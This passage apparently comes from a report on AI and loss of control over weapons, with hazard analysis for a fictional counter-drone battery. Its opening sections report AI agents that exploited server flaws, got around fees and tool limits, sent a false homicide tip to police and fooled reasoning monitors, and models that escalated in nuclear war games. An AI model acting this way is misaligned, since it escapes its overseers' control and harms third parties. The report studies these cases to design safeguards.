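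The October cases were milder, but they arose during more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a token or fee required to access data, and evading the limits of a browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

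In one of these cases, a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. It had been assigned to think up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic attributed the act partly to the model's instructions, which prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The Ukrainian journalist Dmytro Syzov reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026) that the company also gave a broader cause, admitting that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended, is not yet sufficient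 for skills such as search and computer use.

Together these cases support a limited form of the second step. In the four hacking incidents, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no attempt to evade oversight and no coordination between copies. Syzov, however, mentions OpenAI agents that did work together to break into websites, including some run by the Australian government. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog uses the term "agentic misalignment" for a worse problem, in which a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model. Anthropic's researchers have found models taking harmful actions of this sort in scenarios involving blackmail and corporate espionage, and have since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. A model that overreaches only to finish its task has less reason to resist a stop order than one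 with an aim of its own, but it still has some reason, because stopping leaves the task unfinished.

Nobody can yet turn these cases into a failure rate for a weapon. The three incidents in Anthropic's first search involved six runs out of about 141,000, or roughly 1 in 23,500. In the British tests the rate was about 1 in 5. The two counts use different thresholds of severity, but most of the gap probably reflects differences in opportunity, since a model that never reaches the internet cannot attack anyone on it. The October cases have no rate because, as *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out, the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it had reviewed.

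### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how language models would use force if they were in charge. An early and much-cited study by Rivera and colleagues (2024) put several models in control of imaginary countries and found that they tended to escalate. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with American national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Payne criticises this early work for mostly using single decisions or simplified payoffs, which leave no room for reputation or learning.

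Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, designed longer games. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a player's action with a more escalatory one to simulate an accident or unauthorised act, and only that player knew about the replacement.

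Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of one game against itself. The table gives the share of those sides on which the model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

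The last column represents only three cases, and Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 ordered extreme measures that stopped short of full war, a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. The game's accident rule then turned both into full war, so the final escalation was a simulated failure of command.

No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest option they chose was to return to the starting position, which they did 45 times, or 6.9% of the time. Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline, so an assessor who saw only the open-ended games would have thought it restrained, even passive.

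These results are weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. There were only 21 games, and Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effects cannot be fully separated. No people played the same games, so there is no direct way to tell how much of the escalation comes from the models and how much from the rules. The states were stylised Cold War powers and nothing real was at stake.

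The games also do not show models disobeying orders, because the models played national leaders who were free to escalate. For command and control, the results mainly suggest that models could give commanders poor advice. If a staff asks a model for options in a crisis and none of them involves making a concession, the commander keeps full authority but has worse options to choose from.

### Lethal and hard to reverse

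Anthropic's cases came to light slowly. The January 2026 incident surfaced in August, and the police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip. People could contain most of the known harm. For example, the police system had flagged the tip as spam, and nobody acted on it. But if a drone killed people by mistake, an investigation that took two months could not reverse the harm.

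Physical weapons have limits that software lacks. A small attack drone has one warhead and a short battery life, whereas the hacking agents ran for 10 hours or more. This limits the damage one munition can do, however badly its model behaves. Software that assigns targets to hundreds of munitions has no such natural limit.

The point of no return also differs between systems. A commander can correct a ranking on a screen, cancel a tasking before launch, and recall a drone whose link still works, but can correct nothing after the drone's final dive. The third step is therefore true of munitions once they are beyond recall, and of planning software only to the extent that its output reaches munitions without a real check.

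### Safeguards against broken parts and against people

The fourth step is only partly right, because nuclear engineers did plan for adversaries, such as thieves and disobedient crews, though not for one among the system's own components. An AI agent is a component that can look for a way around an obstacle, as a person would. When a fee or a limit on a tool blocked the models in the October cases, they found other routes. A faulty program would more likely have stopped or repeated the same error.

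An AI agent that guesses at the pattern for the 24-step lock on a nuclear weapon is no more likely to open it than random noise is. But the agent does not have to guess if the pattern is in a file it can read, or if an officer will enter it on request. The lock is physically as strong as before, but the designers' analysis assumed that nothing inside the equipment would search for the pattern.

Measures meant for people do not transfer neatly to AI either. Two copies of one model do not usefully satisfy the two-person rule, because they are likely to miss the same mistake. Supervising a model by reading what it writes is also unreliable because, unlike a faulty instrument, a model can produce arguments for its own errors. Anthropic tested monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led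 the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. The company's new live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour.

Barriers outside the model still matter most. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. That is good evidence for the nuclear engineers' habit of relying on a few simple parts, though OpenAI's case shows that a capable model can find flaws in a software barrier.

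The conclusion in step five therefore holds for any system in which a general agent can cause force to be used or stop a commander from halting it. A defence organisation could instead keep such agents out of those positions. This is a reasonable choice, and the best one for some weapons, but somebody has to enforce it, because an agent that staff adopt to manage drone batteries can end up deciding which drones are available to strike.

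### The same model everywhere, until the next update

AI can also weaken a commander's control without any model exceeding its orders. One way is a common-cause failure, in which every weapon in a fleet makes the same mistake. Suppose 400 drones carry the same model, and it mistakes a tractor under a tarpaulin for a rocket launcher. Ten human pilots looking at the tractor might disagree, and one might warn the rest over the radio. Given the same view, all 400 drones will misidentify it, and adding drones to the fleet increases the number that make the error. An enemy who finds one decoy that works can use it against the whole fleet.

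Agents repeat their errors less consistently than camera models do. All four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same wrong company, but Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in only 9 of the 43 British runs. Small differences early in a long task can lead copies of an agent to act differently. Planners should therefore assume that copies will often fail together, but that the failure may not appear in every test.

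An update can change the behaviour of a whole fleet at once. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the hacking incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But newer models are not always safer. Biased reasoning had generally declined from one production model to the next until Mythos 5, which had unusually poor results. Anthropic thinks extra alignment training explains the later improvement, but it has not established a definite root cause, so it has little basis for promising how the next version will behave.

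An update to a weapon could mislead the people using it. In a hypothetical example, an update raises the share of launchers that a unit's drones recognise from 90% to 95%, but also raises the share of ambulances they mistake for launchers from 0.1% to 0.5%. The unit notices the improvement within days. It may not notice the added mistakes, because the expected number rises from one to five per 1,000 encounters with ambulances, and the unit may not have that many encounters in a year. If only half the drones in a swarm have the update, they will also behave differently from the rest, and the commander may not know which drones have it.

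### Automated forces reacting to each other

Each side in a conflict can keep its own weapons within their rules and still lose control of the exchange between them. Suppose two forces have automated defences that answer incoming fire in proportion. Force A returns 0.9 rounds for each round it receives, and force B returns 1.3. One full exchange then multiplies the fire by

0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17

If the product is below 1, the firing dies away. Here it is 1.17, so the firing grows even though A's rule is restrained. If each exchange takes four seconds and the officers need a minute to notice, understand and stop the firing, there are 15 exchanges and the firing grows to 1.17¹⁵, or about 10.5 times its original level. If they can stop it in 12 seconds, there are three exchanges and it grows to 1.6 times its original level. Real forces run out of ammunition and ignore small provocations, so the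 growth would not be this smooth.

A's commander can test A's rule thoroughly, but the outcome also depends on B's rule, which is secret and may change with B's next update. If B returns 1.3 times the fire it receives, A must return less than about 0.77 times (1/1.3) the fire it receives to ensure that the firing dies away. A fixed cap on how much A may fire without a new order is safer because it works whatever B does, but responding to a real attack might require more fire than the cap allows.

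People on each side could try to break the cycle by explaining that the first shot was an accident. This was hard in Payne's games because the opponent saw only the escalation, not its cause. Announcements were also unreliable. Claude did what it announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but 60% of its high-level actions were more aggressive than its announcements. An opponent that learned to trust it in the early turns would have been badly wrong later. The games were turn-based and had no clock, so they show how misreading can feed escalation but not how fast this would happen between real forces.

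Governments may even have a reason to leave people out of the cycle. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. A state that wants its threats believed could see a pause for human review as a weakness, although the pause would give its leaders time to correct an error.

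### What the objections leave standing

No nuclear state is known to plan to hand launch decisions to AI, and the United States has committed to keeping people involved in those decisions. Payne's games, in which models play heads of state, do not resemble any system that governments are known to be building. The argument that AI adds to the risk should therefore rest on two other concerns. A model could shape the warnings or options that reach a leader, and the US commitment does not cover conventional weapons, which are far more numerous.

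The objection that weapons use narrow models rules out more of the risk. A model that can only label an image has no plan to protect and no tools for getting round a restriction, and the Pentagon is not publicly known to use large general-purpose models inside autonomous weapons. For a munition with such a narrow model, the third cause of loss of control hardly arises, and money spent guarding against it would be better spent on trials in snow or smoke. The munition can still share an error with the rest of its fleet, behave differently after an update or get into an exchange of fire with an enemy's automated guns. And if a general agent chooses where to send the munition, the simplicity of the munition's own model does not protect against a bad choice.

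Anthropic argues convincingly that its tests were unlike normal use. The models had been instructed to attack something, their safeguards were off, and they had been wrongly told that nothing around them was real. The company considers such conduct unlikely in ordinary work. A military system would also have clearer limits, and Opus 4.7's response to clues about authorisation suggests that clear limits help. But some of these conditions are normal in war. A targeting agent has orders to attack, a safeguard that refuses to help with violence would make it useless, and it will have mixed evidence about who is in front of it. Armed forces also rehearse on the equipment they fight with, so there is a practical risk that an agent will mistake a real engagement for an exercise. Some models can also recognise tests, which makes good results less reassuring. The incidents cannot be used to estimate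 a failure rate in operations, but they show that the behaviour exists and that Anthropic's testing before release did not reveal how severe it could be.

A final objection is that people also misidentify targets, panic, take revenge and ignore orders, yet armies still rely on them. If an AI system makes fewer such errors than the crew it replaces, refusing to use it could cost lives. This objection is the hardest to answer because the right test is a comparison, and nobody has published the figures for one. Lamparth's comparison favoured the human experts, but it used 2024 models in a paper exercise. If AI does prove better on average, that would justify using it, but not removing the controls. Armies place even soldiers they have trained for years under discipline, divided authority and codes. A model's bad judgement can also spread overnight to every unit, which one soldier's does not,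 so even a lower average error rate may come with a higher chance of widespread failure.

### Matching safeguards to causes

The three causes of loss of control can look alike at first, so the table lists signs a unit could look for in its logs and in repeated trials. More than one cause may be present, such as when an enemy feeds an agent false evidence that its instructions do not cover.

| Cause of loss of control | How it would show itself | Safeguard that meets it |
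|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The error returns under the same conditions, such as snow, heat or a weak signal, and does not consistently help anyone | Trials across realistic conditions; backups of a different design; a safe state that the weapon enters when a part fails |
| Subversion | The errors help the enemy or come at critical moments; software or signals do not match an independent source | Authentication of orders and updates; limits on access; checks on suppliers; a second source that the enemy cannot reach by the same route |
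| A model acting on aims its operators did not give it | Every part works and the task advances, but by steps nobody authorised; the model gets round limits or carries on after a stop order, often with a plausible explanation | Limits and a stop mechanism outside the model; no access beyond what the task needs; live monitoring of what the model does, not only of what it writes |

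## Listing the hazards and setting numerical limits

Before choosing safeguards, a defence organisation has to decide which failures the safeguards must prevent and how often each can be tolerated. Engineers call this hazard analysis. They define the system and its use, list the events to prevent, judge how severe each would be and set a maximum tolerable rate for it. A named official then accepts the remaining risk.

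### A counter-drone battery at an airbase

A fictional battery uses a radar, cameras, a gun and interceptor missiles to defend an airbase against small drones. Its AI model classifies about 10,000 radar tracks a month, of which 100 (1%) are hostile. The other 9,900 are birds, hobby drones, the base's own drones and about 2,000 aircraft with people aboard. When the model raises an alert, a separate device checks for a reply from a friendly transponder. The battery then fires unless the device detects a reply or the crew stops it.

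The definition has to cover how the equipment is used as well as the equipment itself, because the same battery at a desert outpost with no air traffic would have different hazards. The team writes down the airspace, the expected traffic, the modes (live, exercise and maintenance) and everyone who can give the battery an order.

The Department of Defense's standard for the steps that follow is MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), which has four classes of severity. An event is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. It is critical if it could put three people in hospital or cause a loss of at least $1 million, marginal if it could make someone miss a day's work or cause a loss of at least $100,000, and negligible below that. The limits in this table are invented.

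| What must not happen | Severity | Tolerable rate for one battery |
|---|---|---|
| It fires at an aircraft with people aboard | Catastrophic | Less than once in 1,000 years |
| Its rounds or debris kill someone outside the base | Catastrophic | Less than once in 1,000 years |
| A cease-fire order takes more than two seconds to work | Catastrophic | Less than 1 in 10,000 orders |
| A hostile drone gets through because it did not fire | Catastrophic | At most 2 in 100 hostile tracks |
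| It shoots down one of the base's own $200,000 drones | Marginal | At most once a year |

Even if each battery fired on a crewed aircraft only once in 1,000 years on average, a country with 50 such batteries would expect it to happen about once every 20 years.

The standard's definitions have two weaknesses. It defines a mishap as unintentional harm, so a team that follows the wording closely could omit from its hazard list a hostile drone that gets through, and with it the "always" half of the always/never requirement. It also puts one death and the loss of a full airliner in the same top severity class. The standard allows other definitions with formal approval, and a team whose weapon operates near airliners has good reason to ask for them.

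The current version of the standard is still revision E, with a change dated 27 September 2023. Hales (2023) reports in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that the change added a definition of civilian harm and listed reducing such harm among the requirements a programme may have to meet. Under the Pentagon plan behind the change, safety reviews were to consider features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. The Air Force was to draft a revision F if the Pentagon approved one. An Air Force supplement of May 2026, *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (Department of the Air Force, 2026), still refers to revision E.

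### Two ways to find the causes

A fault tree starts with one unwanted event and works backwards. At each step the analyst lists the possible causes and joins them with "and" if all of them are necessary or "or" if any one is enough. Multiplying and adding the probabilities of the causes then gives the probability of the unwanted event.

Suppose the model wrongly labels 1 in 1,000 harmless tracks as hostile, the transponder check misses 1 friendly aircraft in 100, and the crew fails to stop 1 wrong engagement in 10. The battery fires at a crewed aircraft only if all three go wrong:

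2,000 aircraft × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.002 a month, or once in about 42 years

Now suppose that once in 100,000 aircraft tracks, the tracking software swaps the identities of two objects that cross on the radar. The airliner gets the drone's hostile label, the drone gets the airliner's transponder reply, and the crew sees the same mistake on its screen. This one fault defeats all three safeguards and adds 0.02 a month, ten times the original figure. The battery would now fire at a crewed aircraft about once every four years, so the team should fix the tracker before it spends money on a better classifier.

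The fault tree gives this answer only if the analyst thought to include the swap. Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006), in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*, argue that a fault tree does not help the analyst decide which causes to include, so its completeness depends on the analyst's experience. They assessed American missile defences with systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

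STPA begins with the losses to prevent. The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives orders to whom and what information comes back. Next, the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe and, finally, what might cause that. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists four kinds of unsafe command. The table applies them to two of the battery's commands.

| Kind of unsafe command | "Fire" | "Cease fire" |
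|---|---|---|
| Missing | A hostile drone reaches the runway | The battery keeps firing as a transport aircraft comes in to land |
| Wrong | The battery shoots at a friendly aircraft | The crew silences the battery in the middle of an attack |
| Mistimed | The drone is already over housing when the battery hits it | The order arrives after the interceptor can no longer abort |
| Wrong duration | The gun goes on firing after the drone has fallen | The order lapses when the software restarts |

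Some of the boxes may turn out to be harmless. Pereira and colleagues analysed a "fire enable" command, which makes a fictional launch station accept orders to fire. A missing command prevents the defence from launching but cannot cause an accidental launch. If the command arrives in the wrong order relative to "fire disable", the station could stay ready to launch when nobody intends it to. "Stopped too soon" does not apply to a single, momentary command. The analysis ends once the team has examined every command.

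STPA finds the lapsed cease-fire in the table, which a fault tree built from component failures would miss. The software restarts and returns to its default mode, both as designed, and starts firing again. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a real case of this kind. In a planned test, a Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Software on the pilot's aircraft was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly positioned. An antenna was in the dummy missile's path, so the software fired a live missile instead.

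AI adds causes to look for in the last step. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, Cummings (2026) expects weapons to share the problems of self-driving cars, including hallucinations, poor handling of uncertainty, planning failures and hidden faults that only real-world testing reveals. In the battery, the model might hallucinate by classifying a flock of starlings as a swarm of drones.

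STPA does not produce a rate, so an analyst using it would probably find the identity swap but would not learn that it matters ten times as much as the independent errors. It can also miss anything left out of the diagram, such as a maintenance laptop that can send commands to the gun. A team with time for both methods should use STPA to find the causes and, where it has data for the probabilities, a fault tree to work out which ones dominate.

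### From a rate to a signature

MIL-STD-882E combines severity with probability to give a level of risk. An appendix offers example figures for the probability classes.

| Probability class | Example figure | Risk if catastrophic | Risk if marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | Serious |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | Serious |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Medium |
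| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium |

These figures are meaningless without a stated denominator. The chance that the battery fires on a crewed aircraft is about 1 in 90,000 per aircraft track, which makes the hazard remote and the risk serious. Over a year, the chance is about 1 in 4, which makes the hazard frequent and the risk high. The standard accepts missile firings, flight hours, years of service and other denominators, but the programme has to document its numerical definitions. For a weapon that monitors the sky all day, a year is the less misleading choice because it reflects how often the battery faces the hazard.

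The battery's rate of about 0.26 wrong engagements a year is more than 250 times its limit of 0.001. Fixing the tracker would still leave it at 24 times the limit. The standard ranks the remedies, starting with a design that removes the hazard, then design changes that reduce it, engineered devices that interrupt it, warnings, and finally procedures and training. For catastrophic and critical hazards, it advises against relying on procedures and training alone. A hazard log records the initial risk, the target, the chosen measures and the evidence that they work.

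An official with authority under the Pentagon's acquisition rules must accept the remaining risk before the battery exposes anyone to it. For high and serious risks, a user representative of equivalent rank must also formally agree. The risk would still be serious even if the battery met its limit of once in 1,000 years, so the base's representative would have to agree. If accidents or user reports later show that the risk is higher, the officials must accept it again at the new level.

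### More control for software means more proof

The standard assesses software by how bad the consequence of a failure could be and how much control the software has. Together these set the level of rigour, meaning how much analysis and testing the developers must do. The standard does not rely on a failure rate for software, because it describes the probability that one software function fails as "difficult at best" to determine and says that historical data cannot supply it. The table applies the scheme to versions of the battery whose errors could kill.

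| Control category | Version of the battery | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Fires by itself, with no time for anyone or anything to intervene | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| Semi-autonomous | Fires by itself, but independent safeguards have time to stop it | The same |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Proposes a shot that the crew must complete, with several independent checks | The same, without the analysis of code |
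| Influential | Supplies information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
| No safety impact | Schedules cleaning of the cameras | None |

These names do not match those in Directive 3000.09. A gun that gives its crew half a second to intervene may be operator-supervised under the directive but autonomous under the safety standard, where the classification depends on whether intervention could work. The safety standard's test is better for this purpose.

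Developers have a reason to describe the crew as an independent check, because doing so reduces the work the scheme requires. That description is false if the crew sees only the model's label and has two seconds to respond. If a programme skips the required work for the top two categories, it has to record the software's contribution to the risk as high. The programme manager then decides whether to fund the work or ask for formal acceptance of the risk.

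Developers can learn much less from reading an AI model's code than from reading ordinary software. The code of a neural network mostly describes how to multiply numbers, while its behaviour depends on millions of values set in training. A developer could analyse every line of the classifier and still not know how it will label a paraglider. Developers therefore have to rely much more on testing and on barriers outside the model.

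### Why one alert in eleven is wrong

Suppose the classifier detects 99% of hostile tracks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. In a month it gives:

- 100 hostile tracks × 0.99 = 99 true alerts, with one drone missed
- 9,900 harmless tracks × 0.001 = 9.9 false alerts

Nearly 10 of about 109 alerts are false, or one in eleven. A supplier could truthfully advertise a false-alarm rate of 0.1% while the commander finds that 9% of alerts are wrong, because the supplier's figure is a percentage of harmless tracks and the commander's is a percentage of alerts.

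The share of wrong alerts also depends on how often the enemy comes, which the supplier does not control.

| Hostile tracks in 10,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (a mass attack) | 1,980 | 8 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 99 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 (a quiet month) | 0.99 | 10 | 91% |

A crew that trains during heavy attacks learns to trust the alerts, and that habit could kill someone in a quiet month, when a larger share of alerts are wrong. To limit wrong alerts to one in 100 at the usual level of attack, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.01%. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would hardly change the share of alerts that are wrong.

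### When an alert justifies firing

Let p be the probability that a track is hostile, F the cost of firing at something harmless, and M the cost of letting a hostile drone through. If the battery fires, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it holds fire, the expected cost is p × M. Firing is the better choice when

(1 − p) × F < p × M

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a wrong engagement is nine times as bad as a missed drone, an alert should have at least a 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9 probability of being right before the battery engages. In a normal month the probability is 10 in 11, or 0.909, just above the threshold. If the number of hostile tracks drops from 100 to below about 90, the average alert falls below the threshold, even though nothing in the battery has changed.

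A single value of F hides large differences between mistakes. Suppose that shooting a bird or a hobby drone does half as much harm as missing a hostile drone (M), while shooting down a crewed aircraft does 2,000 times as much. About eight of the month's ten false alerts concern birds and drones, and two concern crewed aircraft. Measured in units of M, the harm from holding fire on every alert is 99, and the harm from firing on every alert is 8 × 0.5 + 2 × 2,000 = 4,004. If the transponder check first removes 99% of the crewed aircraft, the harm from firing falls to 4 + 40 = 44, and firing becomes the better choice. The identity swaps would add another 40, which would remove most of that advantage.

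Any rule for firing implies a judgment about how much worse it is to shoot down an airliner than to miss a drone, though many officers would refuse, with some reason, to put a number on it. A battery that fires when the probability that its target is a drone reaches 0.8 behaves as if a wrong engagement were only four times as bad as a missed drone. Stating the ratio lets a commander see this and object. The commander should decide what the ratio is, rather than the engineer who sets the software's threshold.

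The rule also assumes that p is a true frequency. A model's score of 0.95 can be used as p only if about 95 in 100 tracks with that score prove hostile. The formula leaves out the option of waiting for a better look, which is often better than firing or letting the track go when there are 40 seconds to spare.

### The missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

The attack that the American missile warning system is built to detect has never come, which makes it the extreme case of a rare threat. After several false alarms, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes three levels of conference between command posts. Duty officers assess unusual data in a missile display conference, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior officers, and a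 missile attack conference brings in the president.

| Type of conference | 1979 | 1980, to 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Some of the routine conferences were not false alarms, since they followed a change in the position or set-up of a sensor. The count of 147 possible threats is more informative. None was an attack, and better detection could not have improved that record because there were no attacks to detect. If the chance of a Soviet attack in 1979 had been 1 in 1,000, an alarm of this kind would have had only about a 1 in 78,000 chance of being real. The system still had to be sensitive, because missing a real attack would have been a disaster.

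The four threat assessment conferences had different causes. On 3 October 1979 a falling rocket body appeared on radar as a missile from a submarine. Colonel William Odom, who took the call at the White House, said it made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). On 9 November a technician put a training tape of a mass attack into a live computer at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* recounts. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired real missiles in training, and one had an unusual predicted path.

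The alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a faulty chip. NORAD continually sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some zeros with twos. At 2:26 a.m., Strategic Air Command saw two missiles on its display and, 18 seconds later, more. It ordered bomber crews to start their engines. Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were false, because the satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts' displays showed different attacks. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

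A fault tree could have been used to identify the chip failure. The training tape is more the kind of cause that STPA is designed to identify, since the computer processed the data it received as designed. A control diagram would also have shown that NORAD lacked one form of feedback, a display of what it was sending to the other posts. NORAD later installed one, changed the format of the test message and, according to the GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, built a separate site for testing software. In a memo to President Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that the first repair, a program change meant to catch the error, did not immediately identify it when it returned on 6 June.

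Hart and Goldwater credited the people, who "correctly evaluated" what the machines got wrong. Leveson's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Nautilus Institute) mostly credits very conservative engineering for the lack of any loss. The two explanations are compatible. The officers could judge the warning because the designers had sent them data directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD. A battery crew that sees only the model's output has no second source to check it against.

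### One in a billion

The best-known numerical limits on any weapon are the Walske criteria for accidental nuclear detonation, named after Carl Walske, a Pentagon official of the 1960s. The Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters confirms the figures. Before a weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed:

- one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime, in normal conditions;
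- one in a million per accident or other exposure to abnormal conditions.

A separate rule covers the high explosive around the nuclear material. If the explosive goes off at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

*DoD 3150.2-M* (1996), a Department of Defense manual on nuclear weapon safety, applies the limits only to malfunctions of the weapon's own components in the absence of input signals. They don't cover a thief who has the code, or a president who orders a launch because of a faulty chip at NORAD. The limits are also looser once someone intends to use the weapon. After launch and before the final arming signal, the limit for a missile warhead is 1 in 10,000. For a bomb that has received its pre-arm signal, the limit on an explosion that would endanger the aircraft is 1 in 1,000.

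Nobody can test a weapon for a billion lifetimes, so designers have to argue for the figure from the weapon's structure of barriers, strong links and weak links. The argument depends on whether the strong links, which are coded locks on the warhead's power, fail independently. If each of two locks had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in an accident, and the failures were independent, both would fail in one accident in a million. If just 1% of the first lock's failures came from a cause that also defeated the second, the chance of both failing would rise to about 11 in a million, well over the limit. Designers therefore spend most of their effort showing that the locks do not share a weakness.

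Setting different limits for different phases would suit the battery. A gun in maintenance mode has no reason to fire, so its limit can be very strict, and a simple mechanical block can meet it. Once the crew has released the battery to fire, the limit has to allow for the mistakes that come with defending the base.

### The charge of false precision

Critics of failure probabilities have good evidence. Leveson and Thomas cite an airliner's lithium-ion batteries, whose maker had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013, though a fleet of 50 aircraft flying ten hours a day would take about 55 years to reach 10 million hours. Leveson and Thomas also argue that failure probabilities assume random failures, while software and people do not fail at random. For example, a classifier that mistakes a certain paraglider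 for a drone will do so every time that paraglider appears in the same light.

A number can also do harm by discouraging further questions. An official who reads "once in 42 years" may not ask whether anyone considered an identity swap, and leaving out that one possibility made the figure wrong by a factor of eleven.

But dropping the numbers would be worse. Without a limit, "acceptable" means whatever the programme achieved, and nobody can say that a battery has failed. Even with rough inputs, the base-rate calculation shows that a 0.1% false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alerts. A limit is also a requirement, so it can be useful even when nobody can measure the rate. Nobody could observe the rate set by the one-in-a-billion rule, but no single switch could plausibly meet it, so designers had to find something better.

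The team should treat common and rare events differently. A numerical limit works well for false alerts, because the battery's crew can count ten a month, and the team should give a range with it. A rate of one firing on an airliner in 1,000 years is too low to measure by counting. For such cases, an appendix to MIL-STD-882E suggests rating a software defect by the number of independent barriers it leaves between the weapon and a catastrophe. The risk is high if no barriers are left, serious if there is one, medium if there are two and low if there are three.

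Counting barriers requires no probabilities, but it requires an honest judgement of which barriers are independent, particularly as the appendix allows a human action to count as one. The transponder check and the crew nominally give the battery two barriers against a wrong label, so the risk is medium. But both rely on the tracking software to track which object is which. When it swaps two identities, no barrier is left and the risk is high, whatever the classifier's score.

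## Dividing decisions between people and machines

A crew that can stop a weapon is a safeguard only if it has enough time and evidence to make a real decision. A defence organisation therefore has to settle who decides what in an engagement before it designs screens, drills and locks.

### Five decisions in one engagement

An engagement contains at least five decisions, and a different person or machine can make each one. The table shows whether a person or a machine makes each decision for the fictional counter-drone battery and for a planned missile strike on a building.

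| Decision | Counter-drone battery | Planned strike on a building |
|---|---|---|
| What class of target the weapon may attack | Base commander, days ahead | Senior commander with legal advice, days or weeks ahead |
| Whether this object is a valid target | AI model and transponder check, in seconds | Commander, after analysts and lawyers have reviewed the file |
| When to fire | Software, unless the crew stops it | Ship's crew, on a commander's order |
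| Whether to abort | Any crew member, or the software if a transponder replies late | Anyone in the chain with new evidence, until the missile is beyond recall |
| Whether the strike hit the right thing | An officer from outside the battery, using recordings | Analysts who did not nominate the target |

Software can make a decision if people can state the criteria in advance and its sensors can check them. Criteria such as "small, slow, inside the fence and no transponder reply" meet both conditions. A person should keep any decision that may depend on something nobody thought to write down, such as a wedding in the next courtyard.

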